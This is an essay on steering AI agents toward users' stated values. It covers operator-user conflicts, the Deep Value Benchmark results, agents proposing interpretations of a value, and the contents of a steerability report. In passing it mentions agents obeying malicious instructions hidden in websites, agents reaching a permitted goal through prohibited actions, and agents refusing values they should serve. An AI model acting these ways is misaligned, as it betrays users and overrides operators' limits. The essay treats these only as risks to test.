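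It is also debatable whether one company should set the limits. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some rules where they didn't, but the company still decided which changes to make. OpenAI can also learn little about rare values from a survey of that size, because only about ten respondents would hold a value shared by 1% of the population.

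### A shop and its customer

An operator and a user can state values that are both permitted but conflict. Suppose a department store deploys a shopping agent and writes in its system prompt that the store values innovation. Sarah asks the agent for a kettle and adds that she values tradition. The store sells a $60 kettle that one family firm has made since 1931 and a $90 kettle that connects to a phone.

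OpenAI's order of authority places the store's instructions above Sarah's when the two conflict. Whether they conflict depends on what the store means. If it wants customers to hear about new products, the agent can mention the connected kettle and still recommend the old one. If it wants the agent to recommend only new products, the agent can at most offer Sarah a new kettle that looks old-fashioned. In that case the agent should at least tell her about the restriction so she can shop elsewhere.

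One way to combine everyone's wishes is to let companies set limits and let the user's value decide within them. Let $D$ be the set of actions that the model's developer permits, $O$ the set that the operator permits, and $u(x)$ how well an action $x$ serves the user's value. The agent then picks

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in D\cap O}u(x)$$

which is the action, among those both companies permit, that serves the user best. This would satisfy much of what both sides want. Frugal and traditional users face the same limits, and the agent tries equally hard for each of them.

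However, the store in the example has stated a value instead of a limit, so the agent has to weigh innovation against tradition. Suppose it maximises $u(x)+\lambda s(x)$, where $u(x)$ is how well an action serves Sarah's preference for tradition, $s(x)$ is how well it serves the store's preference for innovation, and $\lambda$ is the weight the agent gives the store's value. Say the old kettle scores 0.9 for tradition and 0.1 for innovation, while the connected one scores 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights ($\lambda=1$), the agent picks the connected kettle, by 1.1 to 1.0. With $\lambda=0.8$, it picks the old kettle, by 0.98 to 0.92. Neither Sarah nor the store chose $\lambda$ or can see it. Operators would make their agents more predictable by stating limits, such as which products the agent may recommend.

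The outcome also depends on who deployed the agent. If Sarah sends her own agent to the store's website, the store is no longer the operator. A banner praising innovation is then just text on a page and has no authority over the agent. An earlier version of the rules (OpenAI, 2025) warned against agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in websites, although this banner isn't malicious.

A user's own instructions can also conflict. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception, and place the order if they say yes. If the user asks for cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking. The general rule is that later instructions override earlier ones from the same person. The blogger thezvi argues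 that users should be able to set firmer restrictions on themselves, which would take real effort to undo.

### Values or preferences as the target

The user in the lava cake example has a lasting concern and a momentary wish, and the agent has to decide which to serve. Supporters of value-based alignment would train and instruct agents to serve the lasting concern, partly because they expect values to generalise better to new options.

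*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned the patient's value would recommend any doctor who explains things well, including a specialist, while one that has learned the surface pattern would recommend family doctors, even those who explain little.

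The benchmark recreates this coincidence on purpose. A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers options with value $v_1$ and superficial feature $s_1$ to options with $v_2$ and $s_2$. The user might consistently choose avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. The test question then swaps the features, so the model has to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value:

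$$\text{DVGR}=\frac{\text{predictions of }(v_1,s_2)}{\text{all predictions}}$$

DVGR stands for deep value generalisation rate. The values tested are five of Schwartz's ten values and six of W. D. Ross's moral duties, such as keeping promises and repairing past wrongs. A language model generated the 20 pairs of superficial features, and the researchers kept those that people rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable. Nine models each answered about 12,000 questions in areas such as health care, finance and shopping.

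The models scored 0.30 on average, while guessing would give 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling them to go by deep values raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason before answering lowered it to 0.25, apparently because they focused on the superficial features.

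These scores don't refute the claim that values generalise better. Its supporters say that an agent handles new options better once it has learned a value, but the benchmark measures whether models learn the value in the first place. The value and the feature also predict the user's earlier choices equally well, so a model that relies on formal language hasn't made a clear mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case and acknowledge that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one. In a separate check, people predicted choices correctly 91% of the time, but they had been told the user's value and the features had not been swapped, so they weren't taking the same test as the models.

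A smaller result matters more for steering. When told which values the options expressed, the models matched them with high accuracy, so their main difficulty seems to be inferring a value from someone's choices. The questionnaire test by Yehudai and colleagues suggested the same. Both results favour asking users what they value over guessing it from their purchase history.

Tradition had the highest score of any value, at 0.51, followed by universalism at 0.42. Values that the models themselves rated as unpopular or distinctive generalised better. This analysis is exploratory, but it offers some hope for users with unusual values. It also suggests that agents struggled with tradition in the café search more because they couldn't find it on a web page than because they didn't recognise it. The benchmark can't confirm this, because its questions have only two options and involve no tools,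 and newer models have replaced those it tested.

### Proposing and correcting an interpretation

The main objection to value-based alignment is that values are too vague to direct action. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, notes that guidelines for AI often describe values in unspecific language, which developers have to interpret and may interpret differently in each context. Preferences leave less room for interpretation, but concrete requests can go wrong too. OpenAI's 2025 rules gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

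McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents. This suggests that a value doesn't have to be precise at the start if the agent proposes what it means in the task and the user can correct the proposal. Sarah's agent might propose that "tradition" means a family-owned café at least 20 years old. Sarah might answer that she doesn't care who owns the café, but it should serve the pastries her grandmother used to buy. The agent can then look for those pastries on menus, and it can still use the broader value when Sarah asks for a restaurant next week.

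OpenAI's rules already include something like this for agents. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose exact limits of $4,000 to spend and 24 hours to finish. Once these are set, it must stay within them even if going over would benefit the user.

An agent that asked about every choice would be of little use. It should ask only when plausible readings of the value lead to different choices and a mistake would be serious. If the oldest café in town is also family-owned and serves the pastries, the agent doesn't need to ask. Misreading Sarah's taste also matters less when buying a coffee than when booking a non-refundable hotel.

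The agent's proposal can also influence the user's answer. McKinlay and colleagues point out that agents may shape people's values as well as act on them. Sarah may accept "at least 20 years old" only because the agent suggested it. Offering two quite different interpretations would make it easier for her to notice if neither fits.

Earlier experiments partly support this approach. Prompts that spelled out a trait or value sometimes steered models when naming it had failed, but researchers, rather than the agents, did the spelling out. An agent might make a poor suggestion, such as treating a high rating as a sign of tradition, but Sarah would see the suggestion before the agent acted on it.

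### What a steerability report should contain

Sarah's corrections help with one task at a time. A company choosing an agent for thousands of customers needs to know in advance which values it serves well. OpenAI publishes a set of scenarios called Model Spec Evals, which test whether its models behave as the Spec intends, but following the Spec is not the same as serving different users' values equally well. A steerability report for a deployed agent should contain:

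1. The model, harness, system prompt and tools, with the date of the test.
2. The baseline for each value, counting only tasks that offer a suitable option.
3. The score with a statement for the value and with a statement against it, and the change from baseline in each case. Miehling and colleagues measure the two directions separately because a model can resist being moved one way even when it has room to move.
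4. Effects on other values, such as whether steering towards tradition also made the agent spend more.
5. Results on conflict tasks. Some should set two of the user's values against each other, some should set the user against the operator, and some should tempt the agent to serve a permitted value through a prohibited action. The report should also say how often the agent refused to serve a value it was supposed to accept.
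6. Results from long runs, with scores early and late in the task, both with and without arguments against the stated value.

All of these scores should come from the agent's logged actions, with any ratings of its explanations listed separately.

The report also needs enough runs to support its figures. If about half the choices fit the value and each condition has $n$ independent runs, the 95% margin of error on a gain is roughly

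$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 50 runs per condition, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 20 percentage points, so a measured gain of 10 points could easily be chance. With 800 runs, the margin is about 5 points. Testing ten values in both directions against a shared baseline takes 21 conditions, or 16,800 runs at 800 each, not counting conflict tasks or long runs. A company could save money by testing only the most common values, but it would then have the least information about customers whose values the agent is unlikely to serve by default.
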